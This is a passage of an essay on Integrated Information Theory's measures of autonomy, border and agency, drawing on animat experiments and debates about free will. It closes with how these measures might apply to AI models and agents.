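IIT offers a test for the first condition. An investigator computes Φ for every candidate set of nodes, treating everything outside the set as a fixed background. A set has a border if its Φ is higher than that of every larger or smaller set that overlaps it. In an example from Albantakis's slides, four logic gates, A to D, together have a Φ of 0.24. The pairs AB and AC each have a Φ of 1.0, and the trio ABC has the highest value. D therefore belongs to the surroundings, even though it exchanges signals with the other three. The border is "self-defined" in that it depends on how the gates constrain each other, not on where an observer draws it.

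An animat's sensors always fall outside the border because no other node feeds into them, and its motors do because they feed nothing back. Only hidden nodes can be inside, and sometimes even they don't form an integrated set. *A Tale of Two Animats* compares two animats from the easiest task in the 2014 study that both caught or avoided every block correctly. In one, the hidden nodes have loops to themselves but not to each other, so Φ is zero. In the other, two hidden nodes feed back to each other, and Φ averages 0.11. Albantakis describes the second animat as containing a causally autonomous entity and the first as only "a cascade of switches", where any border around part of it would be arbitrary.

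A harder task in the same study was to catch blocks three and six units wide and avoid blocks four and five units wide. The best animat, which had three fully interconnected hidden nodes and an average Φ of 1.13, got 97.7% of trials right. But the slides list another animat with the same average Φ that scored only 44% on the easiest task, where an animat with no connections scores 50%. A high Φ therefore does not guarantee competence, and an animat can perform perfectly without any Φ.

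The definition also requires stable borders. An example in Albantakis's slides is a logic-gate model of the fission yeast cell cycle, which keeps the same border through every state of the cycle. A reduced version of the network does the same job but does not form a stable entity. Two systems can therefore do the same thing while only one meets the first condition.

The slides combine the two conditions into one test. A movement is a reflex if its actual cause lies outside the set with the highest Φ, and autonomous if it has a strong cause inside that set. This test handles the delayed reflex better than the hidden ratio does, because a network that only passes a signal along has no integrated set that could contain the cause. But it also makes every movement of the faultless animats with a Φ of zero a reflex, even when the movement depends on a memory of which way the block was drifting.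 Anyone who considers acting on such a memory a modest form of agency will find the test too strict.

### Stored input and inherited wiring

Even a cause well inside the border may be the outside world acting at one remove, because a hidden node may only be storing something that a sensor picked up earlier. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues built this worry into a measure of autonomy in 2008, which Albantakis discusses in the 2021 comparison. They reasoned that an autonomous system should not be under the control of external factors, so the history of the environment should be discounted:

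A_m = H(next state | last m states of the environment) − H(next state | last m states of the environment, and the system's present state)

H is uncertainty in bits. The measure is how much the system's present state helps to predict its next state, given the last m states of the environment.

The agent with memory turns its motor on only if its sensor was on twice in a row. If the last reading was off, the motor will be off. If it was on, the motor depends on the reading before. When the sensor goes on and off at random, knowing only the last reading therefore leaves an average of half a bit of uncertainty about the motor. The state of the hidden node removes that uncertainty, so A₁ is 0.5 bits. Knowing the last two readings leaves no uncertainty, so A₂ is zero. Yet when the agent steps left, the hidden ratio of the direct causes is 50%, however much the observer knows about the past.

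Albantakis replies that with a long enough history, A_m may capture only random noise in the system's own units. In a deterministic agent with a known starting state, the full record of inputs fixes everything that happens later, so its autonomy would be zero however complex its network. A device that flips coins would score higher on this measure than an animal that remembers where it found food. Albantakis accepts that discounting memory can make sense for some purposes, but not discounting it altogether, because memory frees a system from its immediate surroundings.

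The reply is a good argument against discounting all of history, but it does not show that stored input is enough to make an action the agent's own. A heater with a delay timer is also free of its immediate surroundings, and few people would say that it acts. How a system uses the stored input seems to matter more. Two people who hear the same warning may act on it differently because they differ in character, and that difference is a natural place to look for what is their own.

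For an animat, the counterpart of character is its wiring, which also came from outside. Mutation and selection produced it under a scoring rule that the experimenter wrote. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis grants that "the animat tries to catch blocks of size 1" describes the behavior perfectly, but points out that the goal in this description is the experimenter's selection rule. Even the animat with two interconnected hidden nodes has at most three mechanisms for drawing distinctions. Albantakis thinks these distinctions could at best be something like "same" and "different", which falls far short of having goals.

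People did not choose their genes or upbringing either, so inherited wiring alone cannot stop an agent's actions from being its own. A more promising difference between people and animats is that people can change themselves. Albantakis cites the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who distinguishes how far internal mechanisms shape a system's responses, how far the system generated those mechanisms itself, and how far it can modify them from within. The hidden ratio addresses only the first of these. Animats cannot rewire themselves during their lives, so nothing they do counts toward the other two.

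*Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022) sketches a way to study this by tracking how a system's transition table changes over time and looking for the causes of those changes. This would give a causal account of the system itself as well as of its actions. The account would lead back to the evolutionary process for an animat and would include earlier decisions for a person. Tononi and colleagues hold that people's responsibility grows as their decisions change who they become.

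### Whether only conscious beings can cause anything

*Only what exists can cause* argues for much more than the 2019 paper does, and neither Juel nor Comolatti co-wrote it. It starts from experience, which nobody can doubt they have. Tononi and colleagues then assume that to exist physically is to have causal power, and that an experience corresponds to the set of units whose causal power over itself is the most irreducible. In their view, only such a set exists for itself, while rocks, cars and even human bodies exist only for an observer. Each unit can support just one entity of this kind, so the neurons behind a conscious experience do not exist alongside it as additional causes. Since only what exists can cause, they conclude that a decision is caused by the person rather than by the person's neurons.

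Tononi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people. One raises a hand to ask a question, while the other is fast asleep and a burst of activity in the spinal cord makes the hand go up. Both movements start inside the body, so a measure that placed the agent's border at the skin would treat them alike. For Tononi and colleagues, only the first has a cause in an entity that exists for itself and is the act of an autonomous agent. For free will, they require that a person not only be conscious but also see alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control the resulting action. If an overwhelming urge to drink defeats a decision to stop, they count the urge as external if it arose outside the part of the brain that supports consciousness.

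Yurchenko (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, objects that this account of free will is either circular or dualist. It is circular if its definition of physical existence already assumes that consciousness has causal power, which is what needs proving. If it avoids the circle by dividing reality into things that exist for themselves and things that exist only for others, it becomes dualist. Yurchenko also argues that the brain's state is already enough to cause its next state, so adding a conscious cause would give one effect two complete causes.

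The charge of double causation is the weaker one, because Tononi and colleagues deny that the neurons exist as separate causes, and they say that this leaves no room for dualism of any sort. But to accept this answer, a reader has to accept a great deal else, including that neurons exist only for an observer. The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Once "exists" means "exists for itself", the claim that only what exists can cause follows with little further argument, but this gives people who use the word in its ordinary sense no reason to change.

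The 2019 measure does not depend on settling this dispute. Tononi and colleagues still let people say that a rolling rock caused a dent in an empty car, as long as they mean a cause that exists for observers. The hidden ratio can be read the same way, as describing how causes are distributed in a network without implying that anyone is there to own the action.

### Choosing the level of description

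The same system can be described as a few large parts or as many small ones, and the choice affects both its border and the causes of its actions. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, show this with the animat that scored 97.7%. They replaced each of its three hidden nodes and two motors with 10 to 17 simple logic gates, which makes 72 elements including the two sensors. Each group of gates takes four small time steps to do what the original node did in one larger step, and the animat behaves exactly as before.

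Φ is 0.032 for the 43 gates that make up the hidden nodes, and higher for the three hidden nodes as wholes. The least damaging cut severs one connection between two gates. This affects only those two at the level of gates, but at the level of nodes it also disrupts how the nodes constrain one another. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that the animat is more autonomous as three nodes than as 43 gates. However, they built the animat to have this structure and could not search every other grouping, some of which may have an even higher Φ.

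The causes of a step to the left also differ:

| What happened | Cause among the nodes | Cause among the gates |
|---|---|---|
| First motor on | Sensor 1 off, A off, C on (1.30 bits) | Two gates inside the first motor, both on (2 bits) |
| Second motor off | A off (0.25 bits) | One gate inside the second motor, off (0.415 bits) |
| Both together | Sensor 1 off, A off, C on (0.35 bits) | None |

Dividing each cause equally among its members, as in 2019, gives the hidden nodes about 71% of the total strength. When the same animat, behavior and moment are described in terms of gates, no sensor appears in any direct cause. The hidden ratio is then 100% if every gate that is not a sensor counts as internal.

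Albantakis and colleagues stress the last row, where the gates account for each motor's state but provide no cause for the combination. They think that why the animat moved left can therefore be explained only at the level of nodes. A reductionist could reply that once each motor's state has a cause, nothing remains to be explained. Albantakis and colleagues' backtracking analysis is more persuasive. When they traced the causes back through the gates, causal strength peaked every four steps at the output gates of the hidden nodes, because many signals pass through those gates. An investigator who knew only the gates could use such peaks to find a useful larger-scale description.

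### What this means for AI systems

Juel and colleagues mentioned AlphaGo and the accountability of AI as reasons for their work, but they tested the method only on animats. On the *Sitemap* page, Juel describes the project as a demonstration that IIT's causal tools can help researchers investigate agency, autonomy and internal control in complex adaptive systems. Juel does not extend the claim there to present-day AI models. The page also summarizes a 2021 talk in which Juel and Matteo Grasso proposed that a theory of consciousness should yield conclusions about non-biological systems too, and should not rely on behavior alone. Their proposal leaves open whether any AI system acts for itself.

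Applying the measure to an AI model would first require choosing a level at which to analyze it. In the simplest layered network, each layer takes input only from the one before, so the direct causes of an output all lie in the last hidden layer and the hidden ratio is always 100%. Backtracking always ends at the input. Neither result distinguishes one output from another, or a sophisticated network from a crude one with the same number of layers. The measure is informative only for systems that carry information over from one step to the next.

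In many AI systems, the border between system and environment is hard to draw. A chatbot adds each word it produces to the text it processes next, and an AI agent may save notes in a file and open them later. If this text counts as part of the system, it is memory, and the actions that depend on it have internal causes, but if it counts as part of the environment, the same actions are responses to input. The experimenters chose the border themselves for the animats. For an AI agent, that choice could largely determine whether its actions count as caused from within.

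IIT's own way of drawing the border leads to a different system, the hardware. Albantakis (2021) writes that the feed-forward design of most artificial neural networks suggests "machines running through the motions", however well they perform. But the argument about computers applies whatever the network's design. Tononi and colleagues take an example from Findlay and colleagues (2024), in which a simple computer of 117 logic gates simulates a network of four gates. The four gates form one integrated whole, but the computer as a whole has no integrated information, even though it does the same thing. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have a little, and the amount is the same whatever the computer simulates. Tononi and colleagues conclude that the computer does not exist for itself and so, strictly speaking, causes nothing.

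On this view, a simulated network could have a hidden ratio near 100% even if there were no entity to which its actions belonged. The same is true of the animats, which also ran on an ordinary computer. Their Φ values are those a physical network with the same wiring would have, and Albantakis says that such models are meant to approximate physical systems. Silicon itself is not the obstacle, since according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain would be conscious in the same sense as people are if its physical parts affected each other much as neurons do.

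Functionalists reject the step from software to hardware. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), computational functionalists hold that preserving the algorithm preserves consciousness, whereas IIT requires the physical causal structure to be preserved. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) takes a position in between, where what matters is whether a digital system has the right causal organization at the right level of detail. The case for functionalism looks stronger for agency than for consciousness. Tononi and colleagues describe the opposing view that explaining an intelligent robot's decisions by its transistors makes no sense, since the program guides its actions and could run on other machines. Someone who wants to know why a robot turned left, or how to stop it from doing so again, needs the causes at the level of the program or network, whether or not the chips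 form a conscious whole.

The design objection also applies differently to some AI systems than to animats. An animat inherits all of its wiring, but when a model learns from the results of its own actions, those actions help cause its later wiring. People still choose the training method and what to reward, so such learning falls well short of a person's ability to reconsider values.

For large systems, measures based on information instead of causation may be the most practical. A_m can be estimated from recordings of a system and its environment, without the complete transition table that the causal method needs. A related technique, partial information decomposition, divides the information about a system's next state into what is available only from the system's past, only from the environment, from either one, and only from the two combined. Albantakis notes that researchers have already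 applied it to convolutional neural networks, which are widely used to recognize images. But recordings cannot replace interventions, especially when a system and its environment keep influencing each other and either could be responsible for a pattern.
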